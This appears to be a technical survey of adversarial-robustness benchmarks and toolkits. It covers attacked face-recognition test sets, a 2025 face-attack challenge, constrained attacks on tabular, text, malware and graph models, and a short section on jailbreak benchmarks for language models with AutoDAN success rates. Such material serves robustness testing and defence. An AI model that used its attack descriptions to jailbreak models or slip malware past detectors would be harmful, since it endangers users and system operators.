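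## Ready-made sets of attacked face images for closed systems

Commercial face recognition services usually don't disclose their networks or gradients, but outsiders can still submit photographs and see the results, which is all the access a fixed adversarial test set requires. The set's creators run attacks once, on models they have access to, and save the altered faces. Anyone can then submit those images to any system and count the wrong answers, as in an ordinary accuracy test. Yang and colleagues also tested two commercial services as black boxes, but a saved set lets other people test such services without running an attack.

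### An attacked copy of LFW

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, made such a set, TALFW, from the LFW photographs. LFW's 6,000 pairs use 7,701 images, and altering one photograph can cause errors on every pair that contains it. They searched for a small group of photographs that covered as many pairs as possible, so they had to alter only 4,069. They computed the changes on aligned crops with DFANet, their feature-dropping attack, then put each altered face back into its original photograph. A commercial service can therefore run its own face detection and alignment on the images.

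The table gives accuracies in per cent. Guessing would score about 50%.

| System | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.47 | 69.28 |
| Microsoft | 98.12 | 70.93 |
| Baidu | 97.72 | 72.07 |
| Face++ | 96.95 | 73.90 |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | 99.82 | 63.45 |

The four services rank in opposite orders on the two sets. Face++ may be the most robust of them, or its network may have the least in common with Zhong and Deng's substitutes. A transfer test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

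### How Zhang and Sun built RobFace

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, tried to make a fixed set whose scores agree with those from direct attacks. They say their suite, RobFace, is the first that can estimate robustness without being tailored to the system under test. TALFW is five years older, but Zhong and Deng did not select its images to match any other measure.

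The published version, RobFace-01, contains 26,336 altered samples covering eight kinds of change: l-2 noise, l-∞ noise, glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and head pose. Each test consists of an original pair of faces, the same pair with one face altered, and the correct answer. A system's score for each kind of change is the share of altered pairs it judges correctly.

For the glasses tests, Zhang and Sun started with 6,000 pairs from three public collections. Their software added glasses covering at most 5% of the image, then adjusted them in up to 100 steps to mislead one ArcFace network. It saved an image whenever the effect was stronger than at any earlier step. This produced about 600,000 candidates, from nearly harmless to highly misleading. The range matters because a set of only strong attacks would defeat every system, so it could not be used to compare them.

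Zhang and Sun then measured the robust accuracy of five face networks with PGD. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best selections so far, looked for a subset of candidates on which the five networks' scores correlated with their PGD results. Two extra terms in the objective favoured images that fool many networks and selections that spread the networks' scores apart. The final selection contained 2,334 glasses tests. (The printed objective has the wrong sign for one of these terms and would favour weak images, so anyone rebuilding the suite should check the released code.)

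### Agreement with attacks and with formal analysis

Across nine research models, the correlation between RobFace scores and PGD results was 0.99 for masks, age, pose and lighting, 0.97 for l-2 noise and lens distortion, 0.92 for l-∞ noise and 0.90 for glasses. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores form a straight line when plotted against each other, not that they are equal. If PGD gave three systems 10%, 40% and 70%, and a suite gave them 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation would be 1. A RobFace score is therefore useful for ranking systems but is not an estimate of robust accuracy. For lighting, Zhang and Sun point out a gap between the two measures despite the correlation of 0.99.

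The nine models include the five that guided the selection. On the other four (three, according to the paper's text), the correlation averaged 0.95, which is encouraging. But with only four systems, two unrelated measures would show a correlation of 0.95 or more about once in 40 tries. The correlations were high for all eight kinds of change, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although all eight results come from the same few systems.

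The suite can overfit to the five tuning models. When Zhang and Sun left out the two extra terms for the glasses tests, the correlation was 1.0 on the tuning models but −0.83 on the others, so the suite ranked the others almost in reverse.

For formal analysis, Zhang and Sun used CLEVER, which estimates how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. CLEVER applies only to the two kinds of noise, and its correlations with RobFace were 0.48 and 0.63. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.67 with nine systems. On the project's page, Zhang and Sun describe the agreement with formal analysis as strong, which these figures do not support. The weak agreement may be due to CLEVER rather than RobFace, since CLEVER agreed even less with PGD.

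### Time saved

Testing a system with RobFace took 14 to 167 seconds per kind of change, depending on the system. PGD took 19 minutes to 3.8 hours, and CLEVER took 70 minutes to 7.8 hours. RobFace was about 50 to 430 times as fast as PGD. Zhang and Sun put the overall speedup at around 200 times.

For each kind of change, generating the candidates for the suite took nearly eight hours and selecting from them took about two more. Computing the PGD results for the five tuning models would add another eight hours at the average speed. Building the part of the suite for one kind of change therefore takes about as long as attacking eleven systems directly. The suite saves time for a developer who downloads it finished and tests every new version of a product, but not for someone who would have to build one to test two or three systems.

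### The 2025 challenge

A competition can keep its test images private. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes one held at the biometrics conference IJCB. The authentication company Youverse and the University of Coimbra's robotics institute organised it. Ten teams asked for the data, and the report covers five.

The teams received clean photographs from LFW and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, along with versions altered by ten attacks. The organisers made the adversarial examples on a single public ArcFace model. The private test set used passport-style photographs, with 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. It included four methods, three of which the teams had not seen in the training data:

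- Grid occlusion draws black lines across the face.
- Bit manipulation changes the most significant bits of pixel values, which leaves visible marks.
- SI-FGSM combines gradients from several scaled copies of an image.
- PI-FGSM applies noise in local patches. This was the one familiar method.

In the detection track, entrants had to label each image as clean or attacked. The table gives error rates as percentages. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one.

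| Submission | Attacked images missed | Clean images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19 | 3.47 | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16 | 16.98 | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73 | 0.43 | 0.9888 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49 | 15.21 | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.4661 |

BioLab-0 won with a small network that learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately, then added up their scores to decide whether an image was clean. It would still stop about 347 of 10,000 honest visitors at an entrance, compared with 43 for Team-Roma's detector. Grid occlusion was the hardest attack to detect, and Team-Roma's AUC on it was only 0.773.

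The organisers ranked detectors by adding up their places on four measures. SaeidUCC's detector labelled every image clean, so it came first on the measure of how few clean images a detector wrongly flags.

In the resilience track, entrants submitted face recognition models. The organisers measured the attack success rate and the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. They combined the two:

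robustness score = (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate)

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, except in the first and last rows. Gradient Ascent's column shows the better of its two submissions.

| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate without attack (%) | 4.11 | 12.90 | 39.24 |
| Dodging, grid occlusion | 71.09 | 73.15 | 53.83 |
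| Dodging, bit manipulation | 81.75 | 99.95 | 94.98 |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.63 | 27.57 | 41.15 |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.00 | 20.81 | 41.30 |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84 | 13.87 | 46.82 |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10 | 10.86 | 47.08 |
| Overall robustness score | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Team-Roma won with a FaceNet model that blurs each photograph before processing it. Among the other teams, Gradient Ascent cleaned the images with a restoration network, and SaeidUCC used adversarial training with PGD. Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur for much of Team-Roma's success against SI-FGSM, which is plausible because blurring also raised an ArcFace model's accuracy on TALFW from 54% to 78%. But Team-Roma's network was also by far the most accurate without an attack, and nobody tested it without the blur. Pretraining on another large face collection gave it a further advantage, although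 the paper's summary says entrants used only the supplied data.

The robustness score is hard to interpret for weak systems. A system that tossed a coin for each pair would have a 50% equal error rate and a 50% attack success rate, and would score 0.25, slightly better than SaeidUCC's model. SaeidUCC's result is weak evidence about adversarial training because the model could barely recognise faces to begin with.

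Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging is easier than impersonation. In the fairest comparison, between the two methods used for both goals, this holds for Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent but not for SaeidUCC. The two most damaging attacks, grid occlusion and bit manipulation, were used only for dodging. Neither searches for a system's weaknesses, and both leave obvious marks that a human guard would probably notice.

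### Defences that pass a fixed set

A fixed set cannot include an adaptive attack on a defence that its makers have never seen. *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) describes a defence that rebuilds each face from selected components before recognition, which removes much of the adversarial noise. On TALFW, it cut ArcFace's equal error rate from 42.5% to 12.1%. The paper also reports attacks that calculate gradients through the defence. One of these, PGD with 100 steps, raised the equal error rate on LFW to 88.4%, far worse than guessing. The two tests may alter the images by different amounts, but someone who had only the TALFW result would badly overestimate the defence.

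The blur that helped Team-Roma has the same problem. An attacker who knows about it can include it in the gradient calculation, and the challenge did not test this.

Face alignment can also make a closed system look safer than it is. RobFace's example inputs are crops of 112 by 112 pixels, and a commercial service may detect, rotate and resize the face again. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that resampling removes much of an attack's effect unless the attacker has prepared for it. Zhang and Sun didn't test commercial services, so their correlations may not hold for those systems.

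### Secrecy and training on the test

A developer can raise a score by training on the test images. Zhang and Sun tried this with one of their nine models, and its score on the glasses tests rose from 0 to 0.98. When they selected new test images with a different random seed, the score fell to 0.52. They suggest keeping the seed secret so that developers cannot train on the exact test images.

They consider the remaining gain, from 0 to 0.52, a real improvement because training on the suite is a form of adversarial training. This may be partly right, but the new selection came from the same pool of candidates, made from the same photographs with the same substitute, so the model may have learned to resist that substitute's glasses in particular. Running PGD on the retrained model would show how much of the improvement was real.

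The operator of a closed service receives every image a tester submits and could keep them for training, so a secret selection is only sure to be secret the first time the tester uses it. Making a new selection takes about two hours per kind of change, but scores are directly comparable only between systems tested on the same version.

The IJCB organisers did not tell entrants the exact mix or settings of the attacks in the private test set. After the competition, Youverse released a benchmark, a dataset and an attack toolkit, according to Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025). Any test images in that release would be unsuitable for another blind competition.

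### How quickly a set ages

The same four commercial services were still vulnerable to TALFW two years after the 2020 tests, when *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* measured accuracies between 68% and 72%, slightly lower than before. A different threshold may explain the small drop. *Face-Off* (2020) repeated its transfer attacks on three commercial services some time later and found that the attacks still worked.

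These checks are several years old, but a change in network design could matter more than their age. All nine models in the RobFace study are convolutional networks. In the ImageNet tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks made using a convolutional network transferred much less well to a vision transformer than to another convolutional network. A transformer-based face system might therefore score well on RobFace just because it differs from the ArcFace network used to make the images.

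Zhang and Sun say that their suite can be used directly on future systems, but they tested it only on models of the same generation as those that guided the selection. Neither they nor Zhong and Deng give a schedule for replacing their images. A maintainer could check whether a suite is out of date by running PGD on a few recent open models each year and comparing the results with those models' scores on the suite. If the correlation fell, the maintainer would need to generate new images with a newer substitute, since a new seed would only reshuffle the old ones.

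## Libraries for tables, text, malware, graphs and language models

Image libraries handle several tasks poorly, including face recognition. An image attack can change each pixel independently, as long as the value stays in range, but a small change to a loan application, a program or a sentence can produce something that could not exist or no longer works. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, explains why norms, which measure the size of a change, are a poor guide for tabular data. A small change usually leaves an image plausible, but in a table row it may break a business rule, which any expert would notice.

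Libraries for these inputs keep much of the attack loop and replace the same four parts of it:

| Input | Changes allowed | Validity check | Size of the change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Any pixel | Values stay in range | A norm | Wrong label |
| Table row | Columns the attacker can influence | Rules within and between columns hold | Scaled distance | Wrong label on a valid row |
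| Text | Characters or words | Meaning and grammar survive | Share of words changed | Wrong label |
| Malware | Parts of the file that do not affect its behaviour | The program still runs | Number of edits or bytes | Detector labels it harmless |
| Graph | Links, or new nodes | Limits on links and on new nodes' features | Number of links or nodes | Wrong label for a node |
| Prompt to a language model | Wording | The request keeps its meaning | Often no fixed limit | Wrong answer, or one that a judge finds harmful |

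### A credit record that cannot exist

Suppose a credit record lists 5 accounts, 3 of them open, and a gradient step raises the number of open accounts to 5.6. Nobody can have 5.6 accounts, or more open accounts than accounts in total. A lender's software could reject the record before it reached the model.

Rounding gives 6, which is still more than 5. Lowering the number to 5 makes the record valid, but the tester has to run the model on it again. If the model's decision changes at 4.5 open accounts, the repaired record still causes the wrong decision, but if it changes at 5.2, only the impossible record did. A tester who discarded the impossible record instead of repairing it would count a failed attack in both cases, and would miss a real adversarial example when the threshold is 4.5.

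The alternative is to build the rules into the attack. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. For the rule a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b), which here is max(0, 5.6 − 5) = 0.6. If two rules must both hold, their penalties add up. If either is enough, the smaller penalty counts. The attack then looks for the change δ that makes this as large as possible:

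L(f(x + δ), y) − sum of the penalties

The penalty's gradient pushes the number of open accounts down and the total up. Raising the total only helps if the attacker can influence it. An applicant who opened three accounts would have 6 open out of 8, so both columns would change, but no applicant can edit other people's records of past loans. The framework therefore lets the user mark columns as fixed. In its data from the lender Lending Club, 19 columns are fixed and ten rules link columns. One rule calculates the monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term, so an attack that changes the amount must also recalculate the instalment.

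On this dataset, ordinary PGD fooled a neural network on 22.2% of records, but none of the altered records was valid, so a tester who discarded the invalid records would have reported a perfectly robust model. Repairing the records with a mathematical solver made a few of them valid, but none of those fooled the network. PGD with penalties succeeded on 9.85% of records, and a genetic algorithm search succeeded on 97.48%.

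### TabularBench

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses improved versions of these two attacks together to compare more than 200 models, which cover five neural network designs and several training methods. The five datasets concern botnet traffic, loans, malware, phishing addresses and survival in intensive care. Each has rules that link its columns, and users can write rules for new datasets in a readable form, such as `Feature(0) == Feature(1) + Feature(2)`.

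TabularBench attacks only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as botnet traffic or rejected loans, and measures accuracy on that class. If an altered record breaks a rule, the benchmark restores the original and counts the attack as a failure. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one design, TabTransformer, with ordinary training.

| Task | Rules linking columns | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that follows them |
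|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Loans | 9 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| Phishing addresses | 14 | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| Intensive care | 31 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 45.9 |

On the loan data, the attack that ignores the rules for valid records seems harmless, probably because its altered records are invalid and count as failed attacks. The attack that follows the rules reduces the model's accuracy to 7.9%. Adversarial training raises accuracy under that attack to 70.3%.

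Accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to choosing a design. On loans, the five designs score between 66.4% and 69.5%, but under attack STG scores 53.6% and RLN scores 0%. The botnet result does not extend to other designs. VIME has almost the same accuracy as TabTransformer on botnet traffic without an attack, but falls to 40.8% under attack.

Simonetto and colleagues describe all the malware models as completely robust because none lost more than two points. But a weak attack could produce the same result, and the genetic search ran for only 100 rounds on a dataset with 24,222 columns. In the 2021 study, an earlier version of that search fooled a random forest on 39.3% of records from a similar malware dataset.

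Measuring robust accuracy on only one class can also give a high score to a model that raises too many false alarms. In a 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard for STG models on botnet traffic, the top entry had a robust accuracy of 98.3%, but its accuracy on all traffic was 43.6% and only 1.3% of its alarms were correct. A reader who looked only at the ranking would choose a useless detector, although the leaderboard also lists the other two figures.

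Other researchers have reused the package. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which tests large pretrained models for tables, uses the same attacks, partly because they came with prepared datasets and rules. Writing the rules is much of the work in a new domain, so a library that supplies them saves more effort than one that supplies only attacks.

### Filtering, repairing or constraining

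*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is one of two studies from 2026 that measure how much the handling of invalid records matters. It compares different attacks on the same models with the same budget. On the Lending Club data, an unconstrained attack followed by a filter left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the model's decision. An attack that kept records valid as it ran, and changed only columns a borrower could influence, produced an average of 2,832.3. The restricted attack produced more because it searched only among valid records.

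Whether records must stay valid and what the attacker can change are separate settings. On a dataset of online payments, keeping records valid during the attack increased the number of successful attacks, while fixing the columns the attacker cannot control reduced it. A benchmark that combined the two settings into one switch would hide these opposite effects.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) introduced AURORA, a tool that runs several attacks on tabular models and discounts unrealistic results. They tested one model, a set of decision trees built with CatBoost, on 1,000 network traffic records, each with two numerical features and two categorical ones (protocol and connection state). The model was 99.3% accurate on these records.

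HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack are decision-based attacks designed for images. The A2PM attack takes account of the structure of tabular data. The table gives the percentage of predictions that each untargeted attack changed.

| Attack | Rules | Predictions changed | After AURORA's discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 81.8 | 0.12 |
| HopSkipJump | Repair at the end | 42.9 | 42.9 |
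| Boundary Attack | None | 68.8 | 0.1 |
| Boundary Attack | Repair at the end | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| A2PM | Designed for tables | 89.2 | 89.2 |

(The figure of 10.2 must be a mistake, because the discount can only lower a result.)

A categorical feature occupies several columns, exactly one of which should be 1 and the rest 0. Without rules, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in these columns. The repair sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0, and rounds whole-number features. It runs only after the attack finishes, so some repaired records no longer fool the model, as in the credit example.

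The discount compares an attack's typical distance from the original records, D, with a plausibility threshold, T. If D is below T, the result keeps its full weight. If D exceeds T by an amount x that is larger than T itself, the weight is:

weight = T / (20 · (x − T/2))

For HopSkipJump without rules, D is 147.22 and T is 4.03, so x is 143.19 and the weight is about 0.0014. Multiplying 81.8% by this weight gives 0.12%. The result discounts the attack as a whole and does not measure how many altered records were valid.

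AURORA also combines its measures into a robustness score out of 100. In the worst case, the model scores 13 against A2PM and the repaired attacks but 73, which AURORA labels "robust", against the unconstrained ones. Someone who tested the model only with image attacks would therefore trust it, even though A2PM fools it on 89.2% of records. Even the 73 is hard to interpret, because nearly all of the 27 lost points come from the drop in accuracy, which AURORA does not discount for invalid records.

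AURORA would not catch the impossible credit record because its rules cover only categories and whole numbers. Its repair step would round 5.6 open accounts to 6 and accept the result. Silva and colleagues leave rules that link one feature to another for future work, but TabularBench and FraudBench already have such rules.

### Words, programs and networks

TextAttack is a library of attacks on language classifiers, such as models that label a film review positive or negative. It builds each attack from four interchangeable parts: a goal, a way of changing the text, a set of constraints and a search method. For example, an attack might replace words with synonyms, under constraints that limit how many words change and require the new sentence to stay close in meaning to the original. TextAttack estimates this closeness by comparing embeddings of the words or sentences.

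That comparison needs a threshold, and a loose one inflates the success rate. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), members of the TextAttack team tested two synonym attacks and found that the changes often altered the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints to match human judgements more closely, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

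Altered malware must still run and do its harm, so the library secml-malware edits Windows program files directly, changing only parts that do not affect what the program does. An attack that instead alters the features a detector extracts from a file, such as its length or the libraries it uses, can produce a combination that no working program has.

Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, measured the effect of this kind of change with their own toolkit. They altered 93 malicious files, and 38 of these fooled the detector they were attacking. They then submitted those 38 to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 60 antivirus products. The average detection rate was 58%, compared with 82% for the original files, and the worst product caught only 6%. The result depends on the edits not breaking the programs, as their design intends. Running each altered file in an isolated environment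 would be a stronger check.

The Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) tests models that label the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation graph. An attacker may change existing links or add new nodes with their own links, much as a spammer creates fake accounts. GRB limits the number of new nodes, the number of links each may have and the range of their features. Without the limit on features, an attacker could give a new node values that no real node has.

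Nodes with few links are easier to attack, so GRB sorts its test nodes by number of links and reports results for easy, medium and hard groups. If an attacker adds one link to a node that had two, the new link makes up a third of the node's links, compared with about 2% for a node that had 50. An average over all nodes therefore depends heavily on how many poorly connected nodes the test includes.

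### Language models and their judges

PromptBench tests whether language models still do a task correctly when the wording of the instructions changes, for example through spelling mistakes or synonyms. Its tasks have known answers, so it can measure the drop in accuracy much as an image benchmark does.

JailbreakBench measures whether an attack can make a model comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. It has a fixed list of 100 such requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. AISafetyLab (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit for the same kind of test, with 13 attacks, 16 defences and seven ways of scoring answers.

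A judge has to read each answer in these tests and decide whether the attack succeeded, because a model can refuse or comply in too many ways for its answer to be compared with a correct label. Two of AISafetyLab's seven scorers search for set phrases, such as those typical of a refusal. This takes little compute, but a scorer that counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success would include nonsense and miss answers that begin with an apology and then comply. The other five scorers are language models, either trained to detect unsafe answers or given written guidelines.

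Judges make mistakes, which become part of the measured success rate. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, m the share of those that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

measured rate = p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f

Suppose the judge has false positive and false negative rates of 10% each. An attack that succeeds on 80% of requests would have a measured success rate of 74%. If a defence cuts the true rate to 5%, the measured rate would be 14%, nearly three times too high. A perfect defence would still appear to fail 10% of the time. Judge errors therefore matter most for the best defences, because few attacks against them succeed.

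A tester who knew m and f could correct for them by solving the equation for p. But a judge's error rates may differ between attacks, since some produce garbled or disguised answers that are harder to read. People would therefore have to check a sample of answers for each attack and defence to estimate these rates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that limitations in their evaluation sometimes led to inconsistent results and possibly unfair comparisons.

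The tests used Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 chosen for its weak safety training. One automated attack, AutoDAN, succeeded on 92% of requests without a defence. Against the 16 defences, its success rate averaged 56.4% and ranged from 0% to 90%. The test had only 50 requests, so one misjudged answer changes a result by two percentage points. These figures are of little use for judging current models, but the spread shows why a result for one defence cannot be assumed to hold for others.

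AISafetyLab also measures how often a defended model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score. Image benchmarks similarly report accuracy on images that haven't been attacked.

### URET and the case for one toolkit

If every domain replaces the same parts, one toolkit could let users supply those parts and reuse the rest. Eykholt and colleagues built URET, the Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit, on this idea. Microsoft's Counterfit already let users run ART and TextAttack with one set of commands, but Eykholt and colleagues say it could not enforce custom rules because neither library supported them.

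In URET, the user defines transformations that change one valid input into another. The toolkit tries them, scores each result by how close it comes to fooling the model, and continues from the best few. For the credit record, a user could define "open an account" as adding 1 to both columns. The search would then go from 3 of 5 to 4 of 6 and 5 of 7, and could never reach a fractional value such as 5.6. Alternatively, the user can write a function that recalculates one column whenever another changes. The method doesn't use gradients, so it also works on decision trees.

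Eykholt and colleagues tried it on three tasks. In the first two, the search scored every available transformation at each step.

| Task | What the user had to supply | Success | Success of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage approval, five models | The columns that may change, and their values | 58% to 100% | 14% to 38% |
| Spotting domain names generated by malware | Permitted edits, and code that protects endings such as ".com" | 85% | 23% |
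| Malware detection | New code for editing program files safely | 38 of 93 files | Not reported |

The search clearly works better than random changes, and the same code ran on all three kinds of input. Altering real inputs also improved adversarial training. The domain-name model, which converts each name into 20 numbers, was 92% accurate normally and 19% accurate under attack. Training on PGD changes to those numbers raised accuracy under attack to 29% but lowered normal accuracy to 82%, perhaps because many of the altered numbers matched no possible name. Training on names altered by URET raised accuracy under attack to 45% and left normal accuracy at 92%.

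The toolkit is less universal because it leaves some of the work to the user. Malware needed new code, and the toolkit treats an input as valid if the user's definitions allow it. In the mortgage test, the permitted changes included the applicant's age, gender and race. Changing these is a sensible way to find out whether a model depends on them, but an applicant could not carry out such an attack, so the high success rates do not measure the risk from dishonest applicants.

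Eykholt and colleagues concede that URET may be less efficient than tools written for one domain, and their experiments do not compare it with any. All three tasks use a classifier's label to decide success. A user could write a different scoring function for a face system's distance threshold or a language model's judge, but would then have to calibrate it. Unlike TabularBench, URET does not come with a standard set of rules for each domain, so two users could test the same model under different rules and get results that they cannot compare. URET supports the case for sharing search code, but domain libraries are still needed to supply data, rules and checks.

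URET has not shown in practice that a shared toolkit is easier to maintain than many separate ones, though in principle it should be. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 projects and counted a project as active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Only five qualified, including ART and secml-malware. URET, TextAttack and GRB did not, and PromptBench's owners had closed it to further changes. An inactive library may still work, but URET had only two contributors and 22 code changes, so anyone who adopts it will probably have to maintain their own copy.

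## What an extensible benchmark must provide

A benchmark is extensible if someone can replace one part of it, such as the kind of input or the definition of success, without rewriting the rest. URET's search code is extensible in this sense. A benchmark's results must also stay comparable after such a change, which requires clear boundaries between its parts and some rules that apply to every attack.

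### Seven parts that should stay separate

| Part | What it supplies | What can go wrong if another part absorbs it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Test inputs, each with its label or reference | Attacked faces lose track of their reference images |
| Model | An output for each input, in the input's original units | A budget applied to normalised pixels allows only a quarter of the intended change |
| Objective | A number for the attack to raise | Attacks written for class scores cannot run on embeddings |
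| Allowed changes | The limits that an altered input must respect | An attack for photographs produces impossible credit records |
| Attack | A search method | Saved images replace a search, so nothing attacks the defended model, as in DeepSec |
| Success test | A yes or no for each altered input | A new largest number in an embedding counts as a new identity |
| Metric | A summary over all inputs | An average over attacks rises when someone adds a weak one |

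Classifier libraries often merge the objective with the success test, because the same label determines both. Keeping them separate lets a benchmark support adaptive attacks. Against the pixel-rounding defence, for example, the attacker needs an objective that ignores the rounding, but the success test must include it, or it would count an attack as successful when the defended model still classifies the image correctly.

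### Rules for every attack

People can break a written threat model by accident, so the benchmark should enforce it by limiting what each attack can access. A white-box attack can receive the objective and its gradient, a score-based attack only the objective's value, and a decision-based attack only the result of the success test. An attack that needs more than this then stops with an error instead of using a gradient without anyone noticing.

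The benchmark should limit and count queries separately for each input. Suppose attack A needs 500 queries on each of 100 images, while attack B needs 10 on 90 of them and 4,910 on the other 10. Both average 500 queries, but with a limit of 1,000 per image, A succeeds on all 100 images and B on 90. Zheng and colleagues' BlackboxBench reports the median as well as the average, which would show the difference (500 for A, 10 for B).

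The benchmark should also keep the best result of each attack, but only among inputs that the attacker tested by querying the target. A transfer attacker never sees the target's outputs, so if the benchmark tried 100 transferred images and kept the best, it would in effect give that attacker 100 queries.

Good interfaces do not guarantee correct code. According to release notes collected by Safety, a package security service, Foolbox 3.3.3 fixed an attack called AdamPGD that had not been using the Adam optimiser. The attack had the right interface, so only a check of its behaviour could expose the mistake. The best check is to run the original authors' code on the same model, images and budget, and compare the results.

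A library's name is not enough to identify the code behind a result. In a recent quarter, only 62.8% of ART's downloads were of the latest version, according to pepy.tech. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact release or commit (a saved state of the code), the test date, the framework version, all other dependencies and the attack's settings.

### Turning a classifier benchmark into a face benchmark

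The following pseudocode finds the smallest successful change for each test item and plots the robustness curve:

```text
function smallest_change(item):
    if success(model(item.x), item): return 0      # already wrong
    best = infinity
    used = 0

    function value(x):                             # the attack's only access
        used = used + 1
        if used > limit: stop the attack
        output = model(x)
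        if allowed(x, item) and success(output, item):
            best = min(best, size(x, item.x))
        return objective(output, item)

    attack(item.x, value, allowed)
    return best

distances = [smallest_change(item) for item in data]
for eps in budgets: plot the share of distances above eps
```

A white-box attack may also take the gradient of `value`, and the benchmark should count those backward passes too. A decision-based attack would receive the result of the success test instead of the objective.

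To test face verification, the programmer replaces four definitions. As before, D is the squared distance between the two embeddings and τ is the verification threshold.

| Definition | Classifier | Face verification |
|---|---|---|
| `item` | Image and label | Image, reference image, and whether they show the same person |
| `model` | Returns class scores | Returns an embedding |
| `objective` | Loss for the correct label | D for a matching pair, −D for a non-matching one |
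| `success` | The top class is wrong | D ≥ τ for a matching pair, D < τ for a non-matching one |

The attack loop, query counter, record of the best result and curve stay the same. The limit on pixel changes also stays the same unless the attacker wears something. An attack that uses glasses, for example, needs a different `allowed` function and a measure such as the area covered instead of the pixel norm.

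Take a matching pair with a starting distance of 0.60 and a threshold of 1.432. Suppose a dodging attack tries four images:

| Query | Largest pixel change (255ths) | D | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | Same person |
| 2 | 5 | 1.50 | Different people |
| 3 | 4 | 1.44 | Different people |
| 4 | 3 | 1.38 | Same person |

The function returns 4, the smallest change that worked. A library that returned only the last image would report a failure.

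The programmer should compute the reference embedding once, outside the counter. Otherwise each attempt would use two passes, and a limit of 2,000 passes would allow only 1,000 attempts. Face alignment belongs inside `model`, so that the attack has to work through it. The benchmark should plot dodging and impersonation separately, because a combined score can hide a large difference between them. A system that withstands 80% of dodging attacks and 20% of impersonation attacks would score 50% on a balanced mixture.

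FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack can be reused because they need only `value` and its gradient. NES, which estimates gradients from queries, needs only `value`. DeepFool takes more work to adapt because it uses a separate gradient for each class.

Two tests can catch mistakes in the new code. The first is to set the budget to zero, which should make robust accuracy equal ordinary verification accuracy (99.5% for ArcFace on LFW). The second is to repeat a published test with the same model, pairs, threshold and attack settings. RobFR's median l-∞ change for dodging ArcFace with BIM is 1.53 on the 0–255 scale, so if the new code gives 3, one of the two programs is probably wrong.

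### Attacks made of interchangeable blocks

The pseudocode treats each attack as a single unit, while BlackboxBench splits attacks into smaller blocks. Zheng and colleagues implemented 59 black-box attacks this way, 30 transfer attacks and 29 that query the target. Separate modules prepare the data and models, apply defences, evaluate the results and analyse them.

A query-based attack in BlackboxBench starts from a chosen image, then repeatedly queries the target model, uses the answer to generate a change, and checks whether to accept that change. To add an attack, a contributor writes the function that differs from existing attacks and registers that function as the appropriate block. A configuration file selects the blocks for each run.

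Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations, each with one attack, target model, dataset and setting. Their best evidence for the block design comes from combining transfer attacks. They tested 98 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 attacks, leaving out incompatible ones. Pairs that included SIA, which applies several transformations to a single image, had an average success rate of 75.1%. The best pair, SIA and an attack on several substitute networks at once, reached 78.5%.

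A benchmark is more useful if it makes combinations of attacks easy to try, because a tester may not be able to find the best pair from a ranking of single attacks. For example, among the ways of improving the substitute, fine-tuning it generally worked best alone, but attacking several separately trained networks worked better with SIA. Zheng and colleagues suggest that SIA's heavily altered images suit separately trained networks better than variations of one network.

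The blocks do not cover fine-tuning a substitute model, which happens in the preparation module before the attack loop starts. BlackboxBench also handles only norm-limited changes to images, so attacks that alter a credit record or use a printed mask would need new rules for allowed changes.

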